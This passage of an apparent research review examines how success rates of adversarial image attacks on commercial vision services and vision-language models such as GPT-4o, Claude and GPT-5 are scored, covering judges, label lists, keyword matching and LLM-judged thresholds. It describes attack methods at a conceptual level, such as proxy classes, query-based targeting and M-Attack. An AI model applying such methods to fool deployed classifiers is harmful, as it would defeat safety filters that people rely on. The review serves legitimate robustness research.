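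Zhao and colleagues conclude that object localization, which they also call object detection, is much easier to mislead than label detection. For the Logit attack, the untargeted rates are 27.5 points apart. But the attack raised the failure rate by 31 points on object localization and 25.25 on label detection, a difference of less than 6 points. The CE attack raised it less on object localization (21.5 points) than on label detection (24.25 points).

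### How many good answers the attacks spoiled

These increases are net figures. The table doesn't include the conditional success rate (the share of initially acceptable responses that the attack made unacceptable), but its figures do put bounds on that rate.

Let e₀ be the failure rate on clean images and e₁ the failure rate on attacked images. As before, p is the conditional success rate and q the share of clean failures that still fail after the attack. Rearranging the formula for the corrupted-instance rate, with a = 1 − e₀, gives

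p = (e₁ − e₀q) / (1 − e₀).

The only unknown on the right is q, which lies between 0 and 1. If every clean failure persists, q is 1 and p is lowest, at (e₁ − e₀) / (1 − e₀). If the attack repairs every clean failure, q is 0 and p is highest, at e₁ / (1 − e₀). A negative lower limit becomes 0, and an upper limit above 1 becomes 1.

With Logit on label detection, 361 clean images had acceptable responses and 140 attacked images failed. Between 101 and 140 of those failures must come from the 361, which gives a conditional rate of 28.0 to 38.8 percent. The same calculation for the other attacks gives these ranges:

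| Attack | Label detection | Object localization |
|---|---|---|
| CE | 26.9–37.7% | 31.4–77.4% |
| Po+Trip | 14.1–24.9% | 29.6–75.5% |
| Logit | 28.0–38.8% | 45.3–91.2% |

The width of the range is e₀ / (1 − e₀) for any attack, as long as neither limit needs capping. That is about 11 percentage points for label detection and 46 for object localization. At a clean failure rate of 50 percent, it would be 100 points, so the published rates could hardly constrain the conditional rate.

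On label detection, Po+Trip did worse than the other two attacks, because its highest possible success rate is below their lowest. The ranges for CE and Logit overlap, so they don't show which of the two did better. On object localization, all three ranges overlap, so the success rates alone don't prove that Logit spoiled more good responses than the other attacks, although it probably did.

The ranges support part of the comparison between services. With Logit and Po+Trip, the lowest possible rate for object localization is above the highest possible rate for label detection, but with CE the ranges overlap. Even where the ranges don't overlap, the two rates describe different sets of photographs, 274 for one service and 361 for the other.

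The true values are probably nearer the lower ends of their ranges, since a service that fails on a clean picture will seldom succeed on the attacked version. If 90 percent of those failures persisted after the attack, Logit's rates would be about 29 percent on label detection and 50 percent on object localization.

Some repairs are likely, however, because the attacks pushed responses towards a few popular labels. Label detection returned 1,162 distinct labels for the clean images but 730 for the CE images, and "art", "painting", "plant" and "grass" became more common. Object localization returned animal labels more often, and its labels per image rose from 2.58 to 3.37 for the Logit images. The service could therefore return a related label by luck for an animal it had missed in the clean image. A lucky label can also hide a real success, if an attack disrupts recognition of a basenji but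 the service happens to return "dog" anyway.

Zhao and colleagues have released all their human judgments. If the release records a judgment for each image, a reader can replace each range with an exact value by counting the images that passed when clean and failed when attacked.

### Where attacked images land

If attacks rarely produce related labels, it matters little whether those labels count as mistakes. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured how often attacks produce them, using seven networks that choose from ImageNet's labels. They started from 19,025 images that all seven classified correctly, so every change of label was a new mistake. Two attacks, PGD and CW, produced 289,244 images that fooled a network other than the one used to make them.

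The researchers used ImageNet's class hierarchy to count how often the wrong label fell in the same group as the right one. The last column below gives the share expected if each wrong label were drawn at random from the other 999.

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong label in the same group | Random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Vehicles | 66 | 56.2% | 6.5% |
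| Musical instruments | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% |
| Garments | 24 | 23.4% | 2.3% |
| Weapons | 7 | 16.4% | 0.6% |
| Aircraft | 4 | 15.4% | 0.3% |
| Mechanisms | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% |

An exact comparison counts every one of these attacks on canine pictures as a success, but only 15.4 percent of them led to a label outside the canine group. For weapons, the figure was 83.6 percent. The effect of judging by meaning therefore depends heavily on what the test images show. ImageNet has many dogs, and canine pictures made up 18 percent of the attacked images in this study.

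A wrong label is more likely to stay within the original label's group when that group is large. Ozbulak and colleagues found that 89.3 percent of the attacked pictures of artifacts received the label of another artifact, but artifacts make up 522 of the 1,000 classes. They include both mugs and cars, and "car" is not an understandable answer for a mug. Before a hierarchy can replace the judge, someone has to decide how high up two labels' closest shared category can be for the labels to still count as related.

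In 71.1 percent of cases, the attacked network had already ranked the wrong label among its top five for the clean image. If commercial services behave similarly, many attacks that change the top label will only reorder labels that were already in the response. The researchers' method may have contributed to this result, because they checked at every step whether the image fooled the networks. An image that has only just crossed into another class will usually be in a neighbouring one.

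*Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) also found that untargeted attacks tend to stay within the same coarse category. It limited changes to 8 brightness levels, whereas Ozbulak and colleagues allowed 38 for PGD. When a network got the specific label wrong, it was about as likely to get the coarse category wrong too on clean images as on attacked ones. This suggests that attacks make mistakes more frequent but not much more absurd.

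Semantic confusion also depends on the choice of attack. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (2020) identified DeepFool, which makes minimal changes, as the attack that caused the least. Even DeepFool sometimes produced a label with a very different meaning from the original when the two kinds of object looked alike. A person may find such an error easy to understand, but a judge who considers only the meanings of the labels would call it a mismatch.

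Ozbulak and colleagues call many of the mistakes in their count plausible misclassifications. Plausible labels can still be false, and people who look at the pictures often reject them. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), five people looked at each attacked image and the network's answer. The network's error rate on these images was 92.04 percent by the dataset labels and 76.78 percent once the answers that people accepted counted as correct, so the viewers accepted about one in six of the apparent errors. The study used other networks and attacks, so it doesn't show how people would have judged Ozbulak and colleagues' images, but one in six is far below the 71 percent that landed in the top five.

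The same experiment found that people's answers depend on which parts of the picture they see. In some cases, people who saw only the parts that had most influenced the network agreed with its answer, while people who saw the whole picture mostly rejected it. In one of these cases, an attack made the network label a jeep an "ambulance", apparently by increasing the influence of a red cross.

### What a second judge might say

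The most common objection to human scoring is that another person might score differently. Zhao and colleagues used one judge, so they could not measure agreement. They recommend that future work use more judges and report how much the judges agree.

People can disagree a great deal about difficult pictures. *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (2023) examined image-label pairs that challenge participants had submitted, expecting classifiers to get them wrong. Human raters reached a clear yes or no on only 61.5 percent of the pairs. In Guo's audit of hard image collections, a single annotator, labelling blind, could decide on only 143 of 200 images.

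Both collections favour difficult images, so ordinary ImageNet photographs should cause less disagreement. Judges also agree more when they are given the right answer than on more open questions, such as whether "tableware" is related to "espresso". In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), an automatic judge that received the correct answer to each question matched human verdicts on 99 percent of 300 items.

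To see what disagreement would do to a success rate, imagine that a second judge rereads the 400 label-detection responses to the Logit images. Like the first judge, this one finds 140 mismatches, and the two agree on 360 images, or 90 percent. Two people who each marked 35 percent of the images at random would already agree on 0.35² + 0.65², or 54.5 percent. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

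κ = (0.90 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.78,

where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Both judges report a success rate of 35 percent, but only 120 images are successes according to both, while 160 are successes according to at least one. The rate is 30 percent if success requires a unanimous verdict and 40 percent if one vote is enough.

Having a single judge is less of a problem for comparisons within the study. A lenient judge would have been lenient with the clean images and with all three attacks, so the finding that Po+Trip was the weakest attack on label detection doesn't depend much on who judged. The absolute rates depend more on the judge, as does any comparison with Liu and colleagues, who accepted all 100 clean images.

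A judge who knows which images were attacked could also be biased, and may look harder for a connection between a picture and its labels when the picture is clean. Zhao and colleagues' judge uploaded all four versions of each picture in one session, so presumably knew which was which. Showing the judge the saved responses in random order, without saying which version each came from, would prevent this bias.

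The zeros in the targeted rows suggest that the judge did not apply the written rule literally. ImageNet has well over a hundred classes of dog. If the 400 images and their target labels covered ImageNet's classes evenly, about five images would show one breed and have another as the target label. Google would probably label most of these "dog", which is a broader category of the target label, so under the rule these clean images should count as targeted successes. The judge recorded none. Either the set contains fewer dogs than this estimate assumes, or the judge expected a closer match for target labels than for true ones, which is sensible but isn't in the rule.

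### What the picture is for

More judges would not settle every case. Zhao and colleagues discuss a photograph with the dataset label "bell cote", a small structure that holds a church bell. After the attack, none of the returned labels had to do with bells or towers, so the attack counted as a success. They point out that it would be a failure if the sky mattered. Likewise, the espresso is a failure if the cup matters. Two careful people could disagree about either picture without either being wrong, because the question leaves open which part of the picture matters.

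Zhao and colleagues regard this as a reason to use human judgment, since relevance depends on what the classifier is for. Their rule may even count too many attacks as successes. Someone sharing photographs taken in a bedroom may want to stop a classifier from recognising the inside of a house. If the attack changes "bedroom" to "living room", the label is wrong, but it still identifies the inside of a house, so the attack has failed. A rule that treats the two rooms as unrelated would count it as a success.

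Confusing related labels can also be dangerous. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies attacks that add text to a picture, counts every misclassification as a success because mistaking one road sign for another could cause harm. A judge using the wide reading would excuse that error because the two signs are closely related in meaning. However, the paper's experiments use ImageNet classes, and confusing many of these with similar classes, such as one breed of terrier with another, would harm nobody.

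The point that relatedness depends on use is a convincing argument against a universal definition of it. It also weakens the success rates that Zhao and colleagues report, because their experiment was not designed around a particular use. The judge treated whatever the ImageNet label named as the important content, although many ImageNet photographs show several kinds of object. A success rate of 35 percent means that, in one person's opinion, none of the returned labels was related to the ImageNet label in 35 percent of cases. A company that wants to detect weapons, or a person who wants to hide a bedroom, would need to score the responses again.

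A researcher can prepare for this by choosing a use for the classifier before the test and writing down, with examples, which answers would count as failures for that use. If judges still disagree, they are probably unsure about the picture or the meaning of a label, rather than the purpose of the test. To check agreement, a second judge could score all four versions of 100 images on both services in under seven hours at Zhao and colleagues' pace, which included taking the screenshots.

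## Targeted attacks on a label the classifier may not have

A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns the target label. If the classifier has no such label, every attack will fail, however weak the classifier is, so the failures are not evidence of robustness. For example, an attacker might want Google Cloud Vision to label a photograph of a cat "Toyota Camry", but Mathew found no such label when he tried to reconstruct Google's list.

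Missing labels also lower the average success rate. Suppose a researcher tries ten target labels equally often, the service lacks four of them, and the attack succeeds half the time on each of the other six. The reported success rate is 30 percent, compared with 50 percent on the labels the service has.

Missing labels may have affected a published comparison. Ilyas and colleagues compare their query attack's success rate of about 94 percent with the 18 percent that Liu and colleagues reported for targeted attacks on Clarifai. To get 94 percent, Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that had every target label, using only the top label and its score. Liu and colleagues took their target labels from ImageNet and looked for something close to them in Clarifai's responses, so some of their failures may involve labels that Clarifai could not return. The query attack is probably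 more reliable, since it can keep querying the classifier, but we can't tell from these two figures how much more reliable it is.

### Does the label exist, and can any image produce it?

For each target label, a researcher needs to know whether the taxonomy contains it, whether it is reachable (at least one image makes the classifier return it), and whether the attack makes the classifier return it for a picture of something else.

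A published list shows that a label exists, but the classifier might never return it, for example because the label's scores always stay below the cut-off. A response containing the label proves that the classifier can return it, even if the company keeps its list secret. The simplest test is therefore to send the classifier photographs of whatever the label names.

If a classifier labels 20 photographs of Camrys "Car" and none "Toyota Camry", it probably lacks the "Toyota Camry" label or returns it very rarely. Twenty photographs can easily miss a rare label, but a label returned for 3 percent of Camry photographs has only about a 5 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

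### Choosing a label the service has already returned

Ilyas and colleagues avoided the problem in their attack on Google Cloud Vision by starting from a picture that already had the target label. They wanted the classifier to label a photograph of two skiers "dog". The labels it returned for the clean photograph included "skiing" and "ski" but not "dog", so they started from a photograph of a dog that it labelled "dog".

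The attack first moves the picture as close to the photograph of the skiers as it can while keeping "dog" among the returned labels. It then changes the pixels to raise the score for "dog", and repeats both steps. The label is known to be reachable because the classifier returns it for the starting photograph. If the picture could not get close enough to the skiers without losing the label, the failure would therefore be evidence about the attack or the classifier rather than the label list.

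The attack succeeded. The final image still looked like the skiers, and no pixel value differed from the original by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, a limit twice as large as in the laboratory tests. Google returned Dog (91%), Dog Like Mammal (87%), Snow (84%), Arctic (70%), Winter (67%), Ice (65%) and three weaker labels. The skiing labels were gone, but several labels still described the scene correctly. The demonstration used one image, so it doesn't provide a success rate for Google.

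A researcher who uses this method on many images should check the labels again whenever the service changes. Juuti, Atli and Asokan (2019), in *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient*, report that Google had retrained its classifier by March 2019 and that the attacked image of the skiers no longer fooled it. They attacked the same clean photograph again, with "Canidae", the dog family, as the target label. By May their attack needed about 500 queries on average, while they estimated that the earlier attack had needed 20,000. The target label and the version of the service had both changed, so the better attack may not account for the whole difference.

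Juuti and colleagues explain "Canidae" as "dog-like mammal", which is almost the same as the label "Dog Like Mammal" in the earlier response. Google may only have renamed the label. If so, a program that looked for the old name would record a failure every time, even though the service still recognised the same kind of animal.

### Writing success as a condition on the whole response

An attacker often doesn't need one exact label. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) point out in *Guessing Smart* that Google has many nearly redundant labels, and that someone who wants a dog to pass for a cat can accept any breed of cat. They therefore define success as a true-or-false condition on the whole response. The attack treats this condition as part of the black box, so the attacker can use any condition that a program can check.

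To turn a person into a bear, they used this rule:

Success if and only if the top label contains "bear", and no returned label contains "face", "facial expression", "skin" or "person".

This accepts "Grizzly Bear" and "Brown Bear" as well as "Bear". After 346 queries, Google returned only "Bear" (65%), "Carnivore" (55%) and "Grizzly Bear" (53%). The changes to the photograph were visible, though Brunner and colleagues considered them small enough to fool an unsuspecting person.

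They also tried to hide the pedestrians in a street scene. They counted the attack as a success only if the response didn't contain "pedestrian" or related words such as "person", "walking", "head" and "clothes". For the clean image, the classifier listed Pedestrian (91%) first, followed by labels for vehicles and the road. After 1,000 queries, only vehicle labels and "Fun" remained. This condition needs no target label, and it matches the danger that a car's software might overlook people.

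Both final responses pass a reading by eye, since neither contains a label that suggests a person. The risk comes when a researcher applies such a rule to hundreds of responses without reading them. If the program looks for strings of letters anywhere in a label, it can make four kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | Possible example | Effect on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A required word matches an unrelated label | "Beard" contains "bear" | too high |
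| A required word misses a suitable label | "Giant Panda" names a bear without the word | too low |
| A forbidden word matches an unrelated label | "Headlamp" contains "head" | too low |
| The forbidden words miss a relevant label | "Clothing" does not contain "clothes" | too high |

Suppose the clean photograph shows a bearded man, and the service returns "Beard", "Facial Hair", "Moustache" and "Forehead". This already meets the bear condition, because the top label, "Beard", contains "bear" and none of the labels contains a forbidden word. Brunner and colleagues' attack starts from a picture that meets the condition and moves towards the clean photograph while the condition holds. It could therefore end at the unaltered photograph and be counted as a perfect attack.

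Matching whole words would exclude "Beard" and "Headlamp", but "Teddy Bear" and "Pedestrian Crossing" would still match. It also wouldn't catch synonyms missing from the word lists. A better way to build the lists is to send the service photographs of bears and people, read the labels it returns, and decide which ones count before starting the attack. The condition should also be false for every clean image in the test.

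### Aiming at a related class on the surrogate

In a transfer attack, the surrogate may also lack the target label. The usual method then fails, because it changes the image until the surrogate gives it that label. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2021) tested a method for this case.

The attacker first sends clean images from each of the surrogate's classes to the attacked classifier and records the labels it returns in a table called the class correspondence matrix. If the attacked classifier often labels pictures of lizards "snake", then "lizard" can stand in for "snake" on the surrogate and is called the proxy class. The attacker then alters pictures of other things so that the surrogate classifies them as lizards, hoping that the attacked classifier will label them "snake".

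For two of their tests, they grouped 150 ImageNet classes into 30 broader ones, then trained surrogates on 15 of these and six target classifiers on the other 15. In Test 1, the two halves contained related classes, such as different kinds of dog. Test 2 was harder because all the dogs were in the surrogates' half and all the cats were in the targets' half. A third test used surrogates trained on ImageNet to attack three classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes. About ten classes appear in both datasets, but the Places365 examples below have no exact equivalent in ImageNet.

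The researchers attacked only images that the attacked classifier had labelled correctly. They report the error rate (the share of attacked images that received any wrong label) and the targeted success rate (the share that received the target label). The table gives averages for FDA, the better of their two attacks, which manipulates the surrogate's internal features. The last column shows the targeted success rate we would expect if every wrong label were chosen at random from the classifier's other labels.

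| Test | Target label | Proxy class | Error rate | Targeted success | Random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | either of two dog classes | spaniel | 75.4% | 69.2% | 10.8% |
| 1 | large vehicle | small vehicle | 75.8% | 65.3% | 5.4% |
| 1 | large vehicle | boat | 59.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| 2 | large vehicle | train | 60.8% | 44.8% | 4.3% |
| 2 | fungus | fruit | 51.7% | 5.6% | 3.7% |
| Places365 | campsite | mountain tent | 88.9% | 59.5% | 0.2% |
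| Places365 | hot spring | geyser | 83.7% | 6.6% | 0.2% |

The highest success rate in Test 1 counts either of two dog labels as a success, but this looser rule explains little of the result, since random errors would have produced a dog only about 11 percent of the time. Targeted attacks can therefore work without any shared labels, but their success depends heavily on the method. The other method, which works on the surrogate's final output, never averaged more than 13.8 percent in Test 1.

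The boat result shows why reachability and attack success need separate tests. Every pair in the table had a strong correspondence on clean images, so pictures of boats could produce the label "large vehicle". But attacks that used "boat" as the proxy class produced that label less often than random errors would, while attacks that used "small vehicle" produced it 65.3 percent of the time. The label was available and the classifiers were vulnerable, so the boat attacks failed because "boat" was a poor choice of proxy class.

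A low success rate can also come from the limits of transfer attacks. In Test 2, attacks that used "monkey" as the proxy for "mustelids", the weasel family, succeeded 24 percent of the time. The rate rose to 81 percent when Inkawhich and colleagues continued the attack with up to 1,000 queries per image. The average rate also depends on which images are in the test. In Test 1, attacks aimed at "snake" succeeded on 84 percent of monkey pictures but only 32 percent of clothing pictures.

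These classifiers had to choose one label from a short, known list, whereas a commercial service can return several labels or none from a list of thousands. The correspondence matrix would still be useful there, because it gives the researcher a list of reachable labels along with promising proxies. Sending 20 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 20,000 queries and cost $30 at the price Google charged in the earlier studies.

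### Accepting a list of similar labels

The April 2026 version of *S4ST*, a paper first posted in October 2024, tests targeted attacks on Google Cloud Vision, Microsoft's Azure and Baidu. It attacks each of 100 images with five target labels, giving 500 attacked images per service. An attack counts as a success if the service returns the target label or any label on a list of similar labels for that service.

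With a single surrogate, the paper's own attack succeeded on average 55.0 percent of the time on Google, 66.8 percent on Azure and 87.0 percent on Baidu. With several surrogates, the rates rose to 86.0, 93.0 and 96.0 percent. These rates are far higher than the 18 percent on Clarifai, though the services, target labels and scoring rules differ.

SASD-WS, a competing attack, produced an accepted label for "street sign" on 79 percent of the images on Baidu but only 2 percent on Google. The 2 percent reflects a weakness of SASD-WS against Google rather than a missing label, because the *S4ST* attack with several surrogates averaged 86 percent on Google over the five target labels. Even if that attack succeeded every time on the other four labels, it must have produced an accepted label for "street sign" on at least 30 of the 100 images.

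Some of the accepted labels are questionable. For "goose", the list for Google includes "ducks", which is wrong but close. For "hippopotamus", it includes "snout", which is a true label for a dog, a pig or a bear. If 12 of the 100 images showed dogs and Google labelled half of them "Snout" before the attack, six images would already count as hippopotamuses. This would add about one percentage point to the average over five target labels, but it could noticeably inflate the result for "hippopotamus".

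### When the correct label is still there

The rule in *S4ST* doesn't require the correct label to disappear. If a classifier returns both "Zebra" and "Goose" for a picture of a zebra, the attack counts as a success, as it would under the matching rate of Mao and colleagues and the targeted success rate of Zhao and colleagues. The classifiers tested by Inkawhich and colleagues returned only one label, so the target label had to replace the correct one.

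Adding a label is a weaker result than replacing one. A service that returns ten labels has room for a false one without losing any true ones, and an application that searches the response for "zebra" will still find it. To count replacements, a researcher can use the acceptability relation A from earlier, where t is the target label, c(x) is the true label and R(x′) is the response to the attacked image:

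Replacement if and only if A(R(x′), t) is true and A(R(x′), c(x)) is false.

Separate totals for the two conditions don't determine the replacement rate. If the target label appears in 55 of 100 responses and the correct label is missing from 60, the number of replacements could be anywhere from 15 to 55. Counting them requires checking each response for both conditions.

Sometimes an attacker only needs to add a label. To flood a weapons filter with false alarms, the attacker only has to make "weapon" appear in the responses to harmless pictures, whatever other labels appear with it. But adding "toy" beside "weapon" would not get a picture of a gun past the same filter.

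### Looking for the target label in clean responses

The classifier may also return the target label before the attack, often because the object really is in the picture. *S4ST* gives an example from a test on object detectors, which find and outline objects in an image. The attack aimed at the ImageNet class "Model T", and an image counted as a success if the detector found at least one car. One detector, Mask R-CNN, found a car in 10.2 percent of the images with no attack.

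SASD-WS raised that share to 19.6 percent, and the paper's attack raised it to 37.5 percent. These are increases of 9.4 and 27.3 percentage points over the clean images, so the paper's attack added almost three times as many detections as SASD-WS, although its total was about 1.9 times as high.

Among the commercial services, *S4ST* reports this control only for Baidu, where the rate was zero. That result can't be assumed to hold for Google, because the services return different labels and the lists of accepted labels differ. On Baidu, only the word for "hippopotamus" counted as a hippopotamus, so the problem with "snout" could not arise. A researcher would need to send the same 100 clean images to Google and Azure, which would cost 15 cents on Google at the earlier price, and leave out any image that already returned an accepted label.

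Photographs of the target object provide the opposite check. In this invented example, each column gives the share of images for which the service returned the target label:

| Target label | Photographs of the object | Clean test images | Attacked test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachute | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Basenji | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snout | 70% | 12% | 14% |
| Goose | 90% | 0% | 40% |

The attack never produced "Parachute" or "Basenji", but only the "Parachute" result is evidence that it failed, because the service may be unable to return "Basenji". "Snout" appeared in 14 percent of the attacked responses, but the attack may have added it to only two images in a hundred. "Goose" appeared in 40 percent of the attacked responses, which can be attributed to the changes in the images because the service returns "Goose" for real geese but not for any of the clean test images.

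## Classifiers that answer in free text

Vision-language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude models, take an image and a written request and answer in free text. They have no list of labels, so a target label can't be missing from it, and they can write "basenji" or "Toyota Camry". But they also return no scores or ranking, and there is no fixed set of terms to put in an equivalence dictionary. The same model might describe one photograph as "a basenji", "a small brown dog with a curled tail" or "a pet resting on a rug".

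To compare the description of an attacked image with the clean prediction, a person or a program has to decide whether the two mean the same thing. Two descriptions of a picture rarely match word for word, even when the same clean image is sent twice, so if any difference counted as a success, almost every attack would succeed.

The problem is much smaller when the user supplies the labels. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, scores how well a picture fits each of several texts. A researcher can give it the 1,000 ImageNet names and take the best-scoring one as its answer, so the dataset and the classifier share a list again. The success rate then applies only to that list. A photograph of a mug may keep its label when the alternatives are "dog" and "car", but lose it once the researcher adds "cup". Chat models can also give an answer that isn't on the list in the request, as some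 did in tests by Kisel and colleagues.

### Distances between words

Before language models could compare descriptions, a program could pick out a description's main noun and measure its distance from the correct label in a word hierarchy. WordNet, the database from which ImageNet took its classes, arranges English nouns by kind. A simple measure of similarity is 1/(1 + d), where d is the number of steps on the shortest path between two nouns. A word scores 1 against itself and 0.5 against the category directly above it.

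The distance doesn't show whether an answer is true. In WordNet, "basenji" is three steps from "animal", through "dog" and "domestic animal", and also three steps from "fox", through "dog" and "canine". Both answers score 0.25, so any cut-off that accepts "animal" for a basenji must also accept "fox". Accepting only the categories above the image's label would solve this, but it would still reject "tableware" for the espresso, even though the picture does show tableware.

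Word embeddings are another option. A program learns a list of numbers, or vector, for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. It then compares two vectors u and v by the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. This works well for "mug" and "cup" but badly for "dog" and "cat", because people write about both as pets that eat, sleep and visit the vet. If an attack makes a model describe a dog as a cat, their similarity score may be high enough for the program to treat the two words as near-synonyms and record the attack as a failure. Sentences are even harder to compare. A program that averages word vectors gives "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" a similarity of 1, the maximum.

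### Keywords from a target image

In an early test in 2023, Dong and colleagues attacked Google's chatbot Bard, since renamed Gemini. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives their success rate as 22 percent on image descriptions. Evaluators at the time looked for a keyword naming the picture's main object. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that nobody had clearly defined "main object" or the matching procedure, which left room for bias and made the results hard to reproduce.

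M-Attack uses a target image instead of a target label. It changes a photograph until several surrogate models represent it much as they represent the target image. In the main tests, it changes each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. The attack succeeds if a commercial model describes the changed photograph as though it showed the target image's content.

To measure an attack's success, Li and colleagues wrote several keywords by hand for each target image. For a picture of a child eating cake, the keywords might be "kid", "eating" and "cake". The attacked model then described the attacked image, and GPT-4o checked the description for each keyword. It looked for the exact word first and then for a similar meaning, so "chew" could match "bite". GPT-4o also had to quote the matching text, which lets a person check its decisions. The researchers reviewed 20 percent of them.

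The keyword matching rate is the share of images whose description contains enough of the keywords. Li and colleagues report it at three levels, which require at least a quarter, at least half, or all of the keywords. With three keywords, that means at least one, at least two, or all three. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses the same version.

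"A child eating birthday cake" would match all three of the keywords above, and "a boy holding a cake" would match two. "A horse eating hay" would match one, so the attack would succeed at the lowest level even though the description mentions neither a child nor a cake. "A family at a birthday party" would match none, although it is closer to the target image than the description of the horse is.

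Some matches at the lowest level are probably coincidences. AttackVLM, an older attack in the same comparison, almost never made the commercial models describe the target image. Only 0 to 2 percent of its images passed the study's other test, which compares whole descriptions, but 4 to 9 percent matched at least one keyword. Descriptions of the clean images would show how many keywords match without an attack.

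In the procedure of Li and colleagues, people choose the keywords and a language model decides which synonyms count, so the keyword rate involves judgment. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) nevertheless calls the keyword rate a "judgment-free cross-check" on scores from a language model, a term that would fairly describe a plain search for fixed words.

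### A language model that compares two descriptions

In the other test in Li and colleagues' study, which needs no keywords, the attacked model describes both the attacked image and the target image. A second language model, the judge, then rates how similar the descriptions are, from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating exceeds 0.3. Researchers call the rating a GPTScore, even when the judge is not a GPT model.

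The judge's instructions assign ratings of 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions of the same subject from different perspectives or with details missing, and 0.3 to 0.5 to descriptions that share only a general theme. A threshold of 0.3 therefore accepts pairs that do not describe the same subject. If the target image shows a surfer on a beach, "a dog running along a beach" might pass.

Later papers kept the instructions. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), for example, reuses the same rating bands. However, several papers from 2026 moved the threshold to 0.5.

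Using the attacked model's own description of the target image as the reference saves labelling, but that description can be wrong, just as the clean prediction can. If the model describes a target image of a stupa as a temple, an attacked image that it also describes as a temple will count as a perfect match. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using a dataset's written reference descriptions where they exist, on the grounds that they give a more accurate assessment.

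As in *S4ST*, the original content doesn't have to disappear. Under its instructions, the judge should not penalize extra information that doesn't contradict the other description, so "a dog beside a child eating cake" could count as a success for an attack on a photograph of a dog.

Both measures also miss attacks that remove the original description without producing the target one. Li and colleagues found vague words such as "blurry" or "abstract" in 76 percent of Gemini 2.0's responses when AnyAttack, another older attack, failed. Many of those responses might have been good enough for an attacker who only wanted to hide what a photograph shows.

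### One attack, many success rates

Li and colleagues tested M-Attack and AnyAttack on 1,000 images and reported the results at seven thresholds:

| Threshold | GPT-4o, AnyAttack | GPT-4o, M-Attack | Claude 3.5, AnyAttack | Claude 3.5, M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 86.8% | 21.1% | 19.4% |
| 0.4 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 8.2% | 61.4% | 4.6% | 5.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
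| 0.7 | 1.8% | 39.9% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.5% |

On GPT-4o, M-Attack succeeds about twice as often as AnyAttack at a threshold of 0.3 and more than seven times as often at 0.5. Four fifths of AnyAttack's successes at 0.3 have ratings no higher than 0.4. On Claude 3.5, AnyAttack succeeds slightly more often than M-Attack at 0.3 but less often at every other threshold.

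The rows for thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 are identical, so the judge did not use the whole scale. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4, however, turned a quarter of all the images from successes into failures for M-Attack on GPT-4o. If the judge mostly returns a few round numbers, it also matters whether a rating equal to the threshold counts as a success. Li and colleagues require a rating above 0.3, while other papers accept exactly 0.3 or 0.5.

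The success rate of over 90 percent in the paper's title comes from a smaller test on 100 images. By the judge's scoring, M-Attack succeeded on 95 percent of them against GPT-4o, but only 82 percent of the descriptions matched at least a quarter of the keywords, 54 percent matched at least half, and 13 percent matched all of them. At least 13 images therefore passed the judge even though their descriptions matched less than a quarter of the keywords.

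The choice of measure can also change which attack looks best. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested several attacks on GPT-5, including two versions of their own attack, VISTA. They used 100 image pairs, three keywords per target image and a threshold of 0.3. VISTA-Victim queries the attacked model to find the parts of the image that most affect its answers, while VISTA-Proxy queries a different model.

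| Attack on GPT-5 | Judge | At least 1 keyword | At least 2 keywords | All 3 keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VISTA-Victim | 97% | 91% | 39% | 22% |
| M-Attack | 96% | 87% | 63% | 24% |
| VISTA-Proxy | 93% | 88% | 35% | 19% |
| FOA-Attack | 92% | 91% | 42% | 30% |

VISTA-Victim leads by one image according to the judge, but it trails M-Attack by 24 images when success requires two keywords. FOA-Attack has the lowest rate of the four according to the judge and the highest when success requires all three keywords. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tested VISTA-Victim on Gemini 3.5 Flash without the component that locates the vulnerable parts of the image. The judge's rate fell from 85 to 83 percent, but the two-keyword rate rose from 29 to 55 percent. On Gemini, the component therefore slightly helps an attacker who wants the general subject but hinders one who wants the details.

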